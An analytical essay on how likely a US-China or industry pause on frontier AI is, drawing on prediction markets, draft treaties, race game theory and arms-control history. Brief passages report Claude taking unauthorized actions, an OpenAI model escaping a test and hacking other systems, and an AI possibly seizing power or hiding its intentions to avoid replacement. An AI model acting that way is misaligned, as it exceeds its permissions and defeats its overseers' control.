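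Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a "surgical pause", which would come just before developers built dangerous AI. Alignment researchers learn more from advanced systems than from primitive ones, so a six-month pause then should help them more than one now. The pause would also have to be short enough that rivals couldn't use it to catch up. The drawback is that people would have to recognise the right moment when it came.

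The best-known request for a pause is an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from powerful technologies. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It had over 25,000 signatures within five weeks, according to the forecasting website Metaculus. The letter covered far more companies than Anthropic's delay did, but the pause it requested could have ended after six months whether or not anyone had made AI safer.

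The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI would instead cap the computing power used to train AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would keep the cap in place until development could go ahead without catastrophic risks. Developers could still train smaller systems, and they would probably learn to get more out of the computing power they were allowed. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result every year, then after five years a training run just under the cap would achieve what had once taken 32 times as much. That is presumably why the draft also restricts dangerous research.

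Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, set a much stricter standard in 2023. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance of open-ended legal restrictions that would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, compared with no government intervention.

Six months of every lab obeying the open letter would have fallen far short of Barnett's conditions. But rules strict enough to make advanced AI impractical for 15 years would meet them, even if no government called those rules a pause. Barnett also thought governments might keep extending a temporary halt. German leaders meant their 2011 moratorium on nuclear power to last three months, but it became part of a plan to close every plant.

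Barnett's definition usefully excludes restrictions that collapse after two years. But it would be hard to use in a forecasting contest, because nobody can observe when advanced AI would have spread without the restrictions.

Other definitions can be met in several ways. A market on Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, counts a "significant global slowdown" by the end of 2027 if at least two of three things happen: three of the top five AI-producing countries sign an agreement, three of the top five labs slow down voluntarily, or three of those countries adopt substantial regulation. The first two could happen without the United States or China signing anything, which might well be a significant slowdown but wouldn't be an agreement between the main AI powers.

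### Forecasts of an agreement between governments

Metaculus has two questions about a treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development. One, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, requires only that the United States and China sign such a treaty. The other, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, is stricter, because countries usually have to ratify a treaty as well as sign it before they become parties. Ratification can lag behind signing by decades. Both countries signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, and neither has ratified it.

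A treaty that only monitored AI development would count on either question. It would be enough for the two governments to promise to tell each other about their largest training runs, even if they kept training as fast as they liked.

Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* comes much closer to a coordinated pause. Governments would have to halt or strictly limit the training of frontier systems, with real enforcement such as inspections, chip controls or sanctions. The United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom would all have to adopt the moratorium. A smaller coalition could also qualify if it committed to sanctions against countries that refused to join and credibly threatened further action, perhaps cyber or military, so the market could resolve "yes" without China's agreement. It sets no minimum length, so a moratorium that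 ended in its first month would still count.

In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives two estimates for a "well-designed" pause, one that satisfies the United States, China and most of the AI safety community. He means a slowdown rather than a complete stop. Each country would monitor the other's data centres, and both would limit training to an agreed rate that gave researchers time to test each generation of AI thoroughly. He thinks a good pause of this kind could gain 20 to 50 years.

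The estimates compare like this, with the Metaculus treaty figures taken from Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*:

| Event | Estimate | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and China are parties to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | 16% by 2030, 25% by 2035 | October 2025 | Metaculus, 22 forecasters |
| US and China sign such a treaty | 26% by 2030, 40% by 2035, 50% by 2040 | October 2025 | Metaculus, 26 forecasters |
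| Enforced international moratorium on frontier AI by the end of 2033 | 23% | March 2026 | Manifold, 9 traders |
| Well-designed US-China pause, if the US sought one immediately | 15% | June 2026 | Alexander |
| Well-designed US-China pause before AI passes the point of no return | 40% | June 2026 | Alexander |
| Legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by over ten years, with no fixed end | 10–50% | 2023 | Barnett |

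The two sets of Metaculus figures are consistent with each other. For both 2030 and 2035, the estimated chance that the two countries will be parties to a treaty is a little over 60% of the chance that they will have signed one. Different people may have answered the two questions, but forecasters seem to expect that a signed treaty would often become binding soon afterwards.

The treaty forecasts had also fallen. In January 2025, 19 forecasters gave a 35% chance of a signed treaty by 2030 and a 71% chance by 2040. That October, the forecasts were 26% and 50%. The forecast chance of both countries being parties by 2030 fell from 20% in October 2024 to 16% a year later. With so few forecasters, a few newcomers could cause changes like these. The October 2025 figures are more than a year old and predate the US government's steps towards setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents,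 which Amodei welcomes in his essay. The hotline might make forecasters think a treaty was more likely.

Alexander's 15% assumes that the American government has decided it wants a pause and approached China, which he calls "kind of a crazy hypothetical" under President Trump. Someone who accepted his 15% and thought there was a 20% chance of such an approach would put the chance of a pause reached that way at 3%.

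His other estimate is higher because it has no calendar deadline and allows for later governments and a warning shot. Repeated chances can turn a low probability into a substantial one. Three independent attempts with a 15% chance each would give about a 39% chance that at least one succeeded (1 − 0.85³), although real attempts wouldn't be independent, since the same obstacle could defeat all of them.

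Estimates also depend heavily on the length of the pause. In an online discussion of AI timelines, one participant guessed about a 3% chance of a coordinated pause lasting more than three decades before AI became capable of a takeover. That guess is compatible with Alexander's 40%, which includes pauses that end after a few years.

A market's deadline can also be either the date on which a pause must be in effect or the date by which one must be agreed. In February 2025, Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* linked to another market that gave a 5% chance of an international pause on large training runs being in effect on January 1, 2028. A pause that governments agreed in 2026 and abandoned in 2027 would not count in that market, but it would count in one that required only an agreement before 2028.

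### Forecasts about one company or one government

Most of the remaining forecasts cover events that wouldn't require any other country to join. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) would resolve yes if one of those three companies announced before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. Manifold ran a copy that explicitly counted a pause of any length.

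Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, the official terms of a contract on that exchange, requires far less. The contract pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses work on any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. In Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development*, even a delayed product release can qualify if the company is large enough and gives safety as the main reason. Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) involves coordination, but only between companies, and it requires a commitment to constrain their AI's capabilities rather than a halt.

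| Event | Estimate | Date | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic pauses all training runs above a certain size before 2026 | 2.5% | November 2025 | 85 on Metaculus |
| The same event | 4% | February 2025 | 59 on Manifold |
| Three or more frontier labs jointly commit to constraining their AI's capabilities before 2026 | 10% | November 2025 | 58 on Metaculus |
| One of four labs pauses any AI research for safety reasons before 2027 | 10–13% | June 2026 | Kalshi traders |
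| A major technology company pauses or limits AI development over safety before 2027 | 25% | May 2026 | 3 on Manifold |
| Anthropic pauses AI training by the end of October 2026 | 40% | October 10, 2026 | Polymarket traders |
| US, UK or EU restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030, 75% by 2034 | May–June 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel |
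| US government removes public access to another Anthropic model in 2026 | 31% | July 2026 | Polymarket traders |

None of the three companies announced a pause on all its large training runs before 2026, which is consistent with the low forecasts. The price on Manifold had been as high as 12% before falling to 4%. Metaculus forecasters thought a joint commitment by three labs was four times as likely as a pause by one, presumably because a lab gives up much less by making a commitment than by stopping.

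Eleven months after that deadline, Anthropic announced its six-week delay. Whether this would have counted is debatable. The question set no minimum length, and Anthropic gave safety as the reason. But the question required a pause on every training run above some size, and Anthropic described a delay to one model's pretraining. If that was the only run that large, the delay would have met this requirement too.

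Kalshi's traders gave a safety pause low odds in June 2026, before two companies were reported to have paused some work. ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027* (2026) recorded a price of 10% on June 3, and Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* showed 13% that month. In August, OpenAI paused work over possible critical cybersecurity risks, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026). At the start of September, Mills and Sabin (2026) reported Anthropic's pause in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. They noted that Anthropic had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its own safety rules.

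On a plain reading, either case would satisfy Kalshi's terms, so an event that traders had thought about 10% likely seems to have happened within three months. This is weak evidence about forecasters in general, because people had traded only about $5,000 on the contract by June 3, including $4 in the previous day. But it suggests that companies were more willing to suspend parts of their own work than those traders expected.

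Anthropic's later delay probably also qualifies for the Manifold market on technology companies, which requires a company to have a market capitalisation above $100 billion or annual revenue above $50 billion. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, so it may have become eligible only 11 days before Amodei's announcement.

Polymarket's 40% is the hardest of these figures to interpret. The exchange posted on X that there was a "40% chance Anthropic pauses AI training by end of month", without saying which training had to stop or for how long. The figure might have been too low if suspending one experiment was enough, since Anthropic had paused some training only weeks earlier, but it would have been extremely high if the company had to stop all its training. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) nevertheless told investors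 in AI infrastructure that the figure was far too high to ignore. The delay Amodei announced affected a run planned for November, too late to count as a pause by the October deadline.

Restricting releases is different from pausing development, because a government can stop a company from selling a model while the company continues to use it internally and train its successor. On June 12, 2026, just after the Forecasting Research Institute had finished surveying its expert panel, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count as the event the experts had forecast, because the question was about a model's first release and Anthropic had already released both.

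Experts who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that AI had become dangerously capable. They also mentioned powers the European Union would gain that August under its AI Act. Experts who expected a later restriction thought that companies' voluntary restraint would make government action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it.

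After the June directive, traders on Polymarket could bet on whether the government would remove access to "another" Anthropic model in 2026. Orrery's *The market moved* put the price at 31%, with about $10,400 traded. This price and the panel's 50% are both forecasts of government intervention, and someone could expect a lot of intervention but still think a coordinated pause very unlikely.

### From a signature to a pause that lasts

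Countries can keep faithfully to an agreement that is too weak to restrain anyone. The earlier formula, P(agree) × P(sustain|agree), doesn't show this problem separately, so it helps to add a step:

P(pause) = P(agreed) × P(adequate|agreed) × P(kept|adequate)

An adequate agreement would cover everyone able to develop frontier AI, restrict the work that creates the danger, and let each side check on the others. "Kept" means that the parties comply for the stated time. With invented values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, the result is

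0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7.5%

On the day of the signing, the first probability would become 100% and the chance of a lasting pause would rise to 25%, leaving a 75% chance that the agreement was inadequate or that somebody would break it. With these values, doubling the chance of a signature to 60% would raise the overall chance of a lasting pause to 15%, and so would making sure that every signed agreement was adequate.

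The published forecasts each leave out part of the formula. The Metaculus treaty questions don't fully cover even the first step, since a treaty without any limits on AI would count. The Manifold moratorium question covers an agreement and much of what would make it adequate, but not whether anyone keeps to it. Multiplying its 23% by an invented 50% chance that the agreement is kept gives 11.5%. Alexander's 40% already assumes a well-designed pause, so the same multiplication would give 20%. Barnett's range covers whether restrictions last, but it includes restrictions that don't come from an agreement between countries.

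Alexander's 40% may also be hard to reconcile with one of his arguments for pessimism. He writes that an agreement with "Pause AI" in its title would probably be a mediocre compromise. If "probably" means fewer than half of such agreements would be well designed, the two countries must have a more than 80% chance of signing some agreement for the chance of a good one to reach 40%. That is much higher than the 50% that Metaculus forecasters gave to any treaty by 2040. Alexander may be allowing more time, since he thinks the point of no return could come after 2040. He may also have meant the remark about a mediocre compromise as a concern rather than a considered estimate.

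As with the chains for doom, forecasters have to estimate the probability of each step as if the earlier steps had already happened. Countries may be more likely to keep an adequate agreement than an average one, since governments that have accepted inspectors in their data centres are probably more serious about pausing and would find it harder to cheat. For example, if countries kept half of adequate agreements but only a fifth of inadequate ones, and the two kinds were equally common, they would keep 35% of agreements overall. Using 35% instead of 50% in the last step would lower the final estimate from 7.5% to about 5%.

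The calculation also covers only one attempt. After a first failure, governments might learn how to write a better agreement, or they might conclude that the other side can't be trusted.

In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute ran a two-day workshop with about 20 forecasters and experts. One group imagined a scenario for 2030, called "Pause Perdures", in which all three steps succeed. In the scenario, terrorists use an AI system in 2026 to hack politicians' emails and cameras for blackmail material, which they mix with convincing fakes. Resignations, several suicides and an assassination follow. Once an Interpol taskforce uncovers the plot, the news coverage drives governments towards a pause.

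The United States then leads other countries into a treaty banning training runs that use more than about 10²⁸ calculations. China resists at first but joins to keep its access to the supply chain for AI chips. The authorities can track the location of new chips, see what people use them for and shut them down remotely. The American government also helps AI developers defend against theft.

The group described how a lasting pause might come about, but didn't give that scenario an overall probability. Participants did forecast many related events. However, only five or six people answered each question on average, and Metaculus warned that the forecasts had low to moderate resilience, meaning new information could easily change them.

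The story also depends on very few groups being able to build frontier AI. By the time of the pause, only three groups of companies and the US government can build a GPT-5-level system, and China is at least five years behind and hasn't matched GPT-4. In reality, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to a passage by Amodei that StanislavKrym quotes. A treaty signed now would have to restrain a much closer competitor than the one the workshop imagined.

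## What would make a pause more likely to be agreed and to last?

A pause would happen only if the United States and China each preferred it to racing. It would last only if both kept preferring it as technology and governments changed, and if each had good evidence that the other had stopped.

### When stopping is in a state's own interest

Opponents of a moratorium often argue that a state should race whether or not its rival pauses, because pausing alone would let the rival win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* tests this argument with a game in which two states each choose to race or pause. Suppose they are equally capable and the winner takes everything, so a state scores 1 for winning safely and 0 for losing safely. If the winner raced, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, in which case both states score −C. If C = 5, losing control is five times as bad as winning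 is good.

When both states make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. A state that races against one that has paused wins about 82% of the time. Putting these values into the paper's formula gives a state the following average scores:

| This state | Its rival | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
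| Pauses | Races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Races | Races | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

At C = 1, the opponents are right, because racing scores higher whether the rival pauses or races. Both states therefore race and get 0.28 each, although each would have got 0.50 if both had paused. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. At C = 5, a state does best by copying its rival, so a mutual pause is stable if each side trusts the other to keep to it. At C = 10, a state should pause even if its rival races. The game changes from the first kind to the second at a C of about 1.6, and from the second to the third at about 8.9.

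A treaty with good inspections would help most in the middle range, where states race only because they fear the other side. Below that range, states would also need penalties for racing, or some other reason to stop. Above it, they would hardly need a treaty.

Anything that makes losing the race less frightening also makes a pause easier. If the loser of a safe race still scored 0.3, perhaps because the winner shared the benefits, the two thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty about who would win has a similar effect, because a state can't be as sure that it would gain from cutting corners.

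A clear lead can make the leading state more willing to pause and the follower less willing. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. For values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader would pause and the follower would race, because cutting corners is the follower's best hope of catching up. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead over China at around seven months, which could make the United States more willing to pause and China less willing.

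These results depend heavily on the 15% figure. The paper bases it loosely on surveys, including AI Impacts' figures for the share of researchers who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. But that share isn't an estimate of the risk, and governments will act on their own estimates. If leaders put the risk from racing at 1.5% and expected to gain just as much speed, a mutual pause would be stable only if C were above about 25, meaning they thought losing control was more than about 25 times as bad as winning was good, instead of 1.6 times.

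The model also assumes, optimistically, that two states that pause will still get superintelligence in the end and that it is certain to be safe. Leaders who expect a pause to last beyond their own careers may value it much less. If a mutual pause were worth 0.25 to each state instead of 0.50, the first threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 3.6.

The paper lists other simplifications, such as allowing each state only one move and treating it as a single person. Adding more states would probably make pausing harder. American presidents also face elections every four years, which gives them a reason to care more about a visible economic boom than a disaster that may never happen.

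### Checking that nobody is cheating

The most detailed plan for verifying a pause is MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The 10²⁴ limit is tight. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many calculations, and the treaty that forecasters imagined at the 2023 Metaculus workshop set its limit 10,000 times higher.

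Enforcement would begin with chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. They would also track new chips from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility where inspectors had physical access.

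The 16-chip limit makes a secret project difficult at present. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ calculations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the treaty's cap. A cheater would have to connect many such groups of chips or find a much more efficient way to train.

More efficient training is the bigger worry in the long run. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, 16 chips could do what takes about 3,900 today, and eventually governments would have to monitor home computers. Efficiency can also improve in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computing power at once.

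For this reason the treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide. The number of people able to do such research is probably in the thousands or tens of thousands, so governments could interview many of them and protect those who report violations. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research. The research ban is probably the weakest part of the plan, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm with very little equipment, whereas chips take up space and use electricity.

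Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement could fail if a government inside it ran a secret project, a country outside it caught up, or someone found an approach to AI that needs far fewer chips. They estimate that an American pause without China would gain only about six months, and that one without global enforcement would gain a couple of years. World leaders who suspected a secret project might have to choose between letting it continue and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

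In 2025, Scher and colleagues believed that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. The plan mostly controls how people train new models and leaves them free to run existing ones. Scher and colleagues warned that if existing models could do a substantial part of AI research, governments would also have to control what people used them for. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. If he is right, a treaty signed now would already have to be more intrusive than the one MIRI drafted. Waiting for political will to grow could therefore make an adequate pause less likely.

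### Agreeing how a pause would end

A government may refuse to join a pause if it can't see how it would get out. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None specified conditions that would show the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. Their exit terms mainly covered what happens when a member wants to leave early.

Good conditions for ending a pause are hard to write because the ones that are easy to check are poor measures of the danger. A five-year limit is easy to check, but AI may be no safer when it expires. Governments could count accidents involving AI instead, but a few years without accidents from today's systems wouldn't show that more powerful ones were safe, and someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause an accident on purpose. A council of experts could judge the danger directly, but governments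 would then have to accept a judgment they might disagree with.

Finke proposes starting the pause first and settling the conditions for relaxing its limits later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the pause by two years or let it end. A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took that long to build, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

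The plan gives governments a way out, which should make them more willing to sign, but it also gives them ways to undermine the pause. A country that expected to win a renewed race could reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire. Finke concedes that companies confident that the pause would soon end could spend the remaining time preparing to speed up. He suggests that if unanimity looks too unlikely, a chosen subset of members could approve the conditions. This would make it harder for one country to block them, but might discourage that country from joining.

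MIRI has a much longer pause in mind, potentially lasting decades. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. P(pause) should therefore be higher for Finke's agreement than for MIRI's.

### What AI companies asked for in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by employees of frontier labs, says that society may need "the option to buy time". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research, but doesn't call for anyone to use them. The statement had 1,171 signatories in one published version and more than 1,300 by another count, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

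Some signatories wanted more than an option. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. But Amodei signed it and still opposes a halt, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to how many lab employees want to stop. The tools would still matter for P(pause), because they would make any later agreement more likely to be adequate.

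Company leaders went further in September. On the 12th, Amodei called for slower development, and within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed the idea, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Within days, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that the wider industry was split over whether to coordinate a slowdown.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would also give evaluators access, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The second step is harder because, as Amodei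 notes, some kinds of coordination between competitors raise legal problems and would need government support.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. He says an extra year or two spent on alignment now could greatly reduce the risk. In his November essay, he opposed a full stop because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose its benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

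Anthropic's first speed limit for itself was a modest one. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on improving future models. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, points out that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver needs to stop, and that Amodei is offering to slow down to 85.

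In his calculation, Häggström assumes that after self-improvement takes off, AI needs six more generations to reach the dangerous level. Six voluntary waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks, far short of the extra year or two that Amodei says would help so much. Six legally required waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which might be enough by that standard. Either could add less time, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited.

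### Washington, Beijing and the public

President Trump first responded to the September calls by blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On September 29 he brought leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to the White House, where they signed a one-page accord that he called "morally binding". The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

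Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Outside evaluators could eventually help verify a slowdown, but the accord's terms would not slow anyone down. In November, Bloomberg reported that Trump had told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

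Talks with China have produced similar commitments. Fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda before Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, according to Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The meeting led to the planned hotline for reporting AI incidents. After the two leaders met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. According to China's account, the countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Neither phrase commits anyone to train fewer or smaller models.

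Amodei ranks possible next agreements by difficulty. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Joint rules for testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still, as ABC News reports. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. A halt would be harder than any of these.

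How China would respond to a serious offer may be the largest unknown. Earlier in 2026 Amodei wrote that he couldn't see how anyone could persuade authoritarian countries to stop, given AI's economic and military value. Critics of a ban have pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which announced a plan to build superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. But a company's plans during a race are weak evidence of what its government would do if the United States offered to stop too. In the race model, China's response would depend on how much its leaders fear losing control, and outsiders can learn little about that from their public statements.

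American voters are less of an obstacle. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, a policy the institute campaigns for. This is much more demanding than the six-month pause that about 60% supported in 2023, but it was at least as popular. Opinion may have hardened between the two polls, or people may not pay much attention to how long a pause would last. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll as corroboration, but that poll is from 2023 and found that 61% thought AI threatened humanity's future, which isn't the same as wanting a ban.

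The polls suggest that an American president who sought a pause could win public support for it, but they don't show whether that support would survive a recession blamed on the pause or news that China was cheating.

### What earlier agreements can and can't tell us

In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert says slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear treaties. Three earlier attempts at restraint show some of the reasons, though one succeeded.

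The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, without a treaty or inspectors, while they negotiated a permanent ban. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. Testing in secret was hard because other countries could easily detect a large explosion in the atmosphere. But the moratorium didn't stop governments from secretly preparing to test again, and soon after resuming, the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history. An AI pause would have the same weakness if companies could use it to stockpile chips and plan their next training runs.

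The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was more formal. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the size of their warships and guns, and a country that wanted to leave had to give two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. Before then, the navies had moved much of their competition to cruisers, because the treaty limited how large a cruiser could be but not how many a country could build. Finke notes that several members broke the treaty in spirit or outright. A cap on computing power would similarly encourage AI companies to compete by improving their algorithms.

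The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has lasted nearly 40 years. It grew out of the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which countries agreed to study the problem but accepted no binding limits. Scientists could measure the damage, companies could develop substitutes, and richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that did not join. Finke borrows the idea of settling details later, but would limit AI from the first day because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer thinned. AI also lacks an obvious substitute. Specialised systems for medicine or driving, which MIRI's treaty would allow, could supply some of the benefits of superintelligence but not the military advantage.

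Any base rate drawn from cases like these depends on which cases people choose and what they count as success. Two of the three lasted at least five years, which suggests a 67% chance that an AI pause would too. But in 1974, geneticists voluntarily stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they ended the pause after about seven months, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety rules. Counting that as a failure lowers the figure to 50%, although the pause had arguably achieved its purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, but Boris Yeltsin admitted that his country had violated it, so whether it counts as a success depends on whether the test is the treaty's survival or everyone's compliance.

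The larger problem is that a list of agreements leaves out the cases where rivals failed to reach one. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed putting nuclear technology under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. Even a perfect list could help estimate only how likely countries are to keep an agreement, not how likely they are to make one. No country in these examples had to give up a technology that it expected to transform its whole economy, so a government might find an AI pause much harder to accept than a limit on battleships.

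## How do the two probabilities depend on each other?

Anyone's P(doom) already includes a guess about whether governments will pause AI development. Splitting the future into two cases makes the guess visible:

P(doom) = P(doom|pause) × P(pause) + P(doom|no pause) × (1 − P(pause))

Suppose Tara puts the chance of doom at 10% with a pause and 30% without one, and thinks a pause is 15% likely. Her P(doom) is 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.85, or 27%. Sam accepts her 10% and 30% but thinks a pause is 60% likely, so his P(doom) is 18%. They disagree only about how likely governments are to agree to a pause, but someone who heard only the totals would conclude that Sam was less afraid of AI.

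A person's published P(doom) can depend heavily on how likely they think a pause is. PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, attributes "the remaining 60%" largely to a pause, which implies a P(doom) of 40%. Suppose "largely" means 45 of the 60 points, and that a pause would always prevent doom. Meindertsma would then put the chance of a pause at 45% and the chance of doom without one at 40/55, or 73%. Someone who agreed with him about the chance of doom without a pause, but thought a pause only 5% likely, would have a P(doom) of 69%.

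The Harvard survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked people to assume that nobody will impede AI companies. Answers to questions like this are estimates of something close to P(doom|no pause), which should be higher than overall P(doom) for anyone who thinks a pause would help.

In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander considers whether his 40% chance of a pause should lower his P(doom) from 20% to 12%, which would be right if a pause always prevented doom. He decides it shouldn't, partly because he expects a pause mostly to delay the danger, and delay alone doesn't lower a P(doom) that has no deadline. It would lower a ten-year forecast like Hubinger's a lot. Alexander guesses that his P(doom) is a few points above 20% if there is no pause, and a few points below 20% once the possibility of a pause is included. If "a few" means two, his P(doom|pause) is 12%, because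 0.4 × 12% + 0.6 × 22% = 18%.

### Warning shots and other shared causes

Alexander's other reason is that pauses are more likely in worlds where AI would have gone fairly well anyway. If AI advances slowly, for example, governments have longer to negotiate and researchers have longer to work on alignment. But strong evidence that alignment is hard would make doom look more likely and also give governments more reason to pause.

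A warning shot could have both kinds of effect. Alexander counts an event as a warning shot only if it frightens people as much as terrorism did after September 11, 2001, or COVID did in March 2020. He thinks there is a 50% chance of one before AI passes the point of no return. AI systems still make bizarre mistakes, and one might do something horrible without waiting until it could succeed. Even a rational system might try to seize power despite poor odds if it expected its developers to replace it soon. But people may be slow to put AI in charge of anything dangerous, and companies can dismiss small failures as ordinary bugs. A superintelligence might also emerge inside a lab and be clever enough to hide its intentions.

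People could reasonably react to the same warning shot in different ways. Someone who had thought AI was safe should become more worried, but a person who had feared that misaligned systems would stay hidden until it was too late might be relieved that one had been detected.

A warning shot would probably make a pause more likely, but the evidence is thin. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that Engagious, a messaging consultancy, ran in July and August. Both conservatives and liberals responded well to an argument for safety guardrails that included the story of an OpenAI model that escaped from a test and hacked other systems. But focus groups are small, the argument also covered jobs and harm to children, and guardrails are much less demanding than a pause.

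*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that warning shots won't stop a race. Suppose two developers are competing for a prize worth 10, and deploying the technology brings each of them an expected loss of 50 from catastrophe, whoever deploys it. A developer that deploys first gets 10 − 50 = −40, and one that lets its rival go first gets −50. If a warning shot convinces both that the expected loss is really 500, the payoffs become −490 and −500. Going first is still better by 10, because the loss from catastrophe is the same either way.

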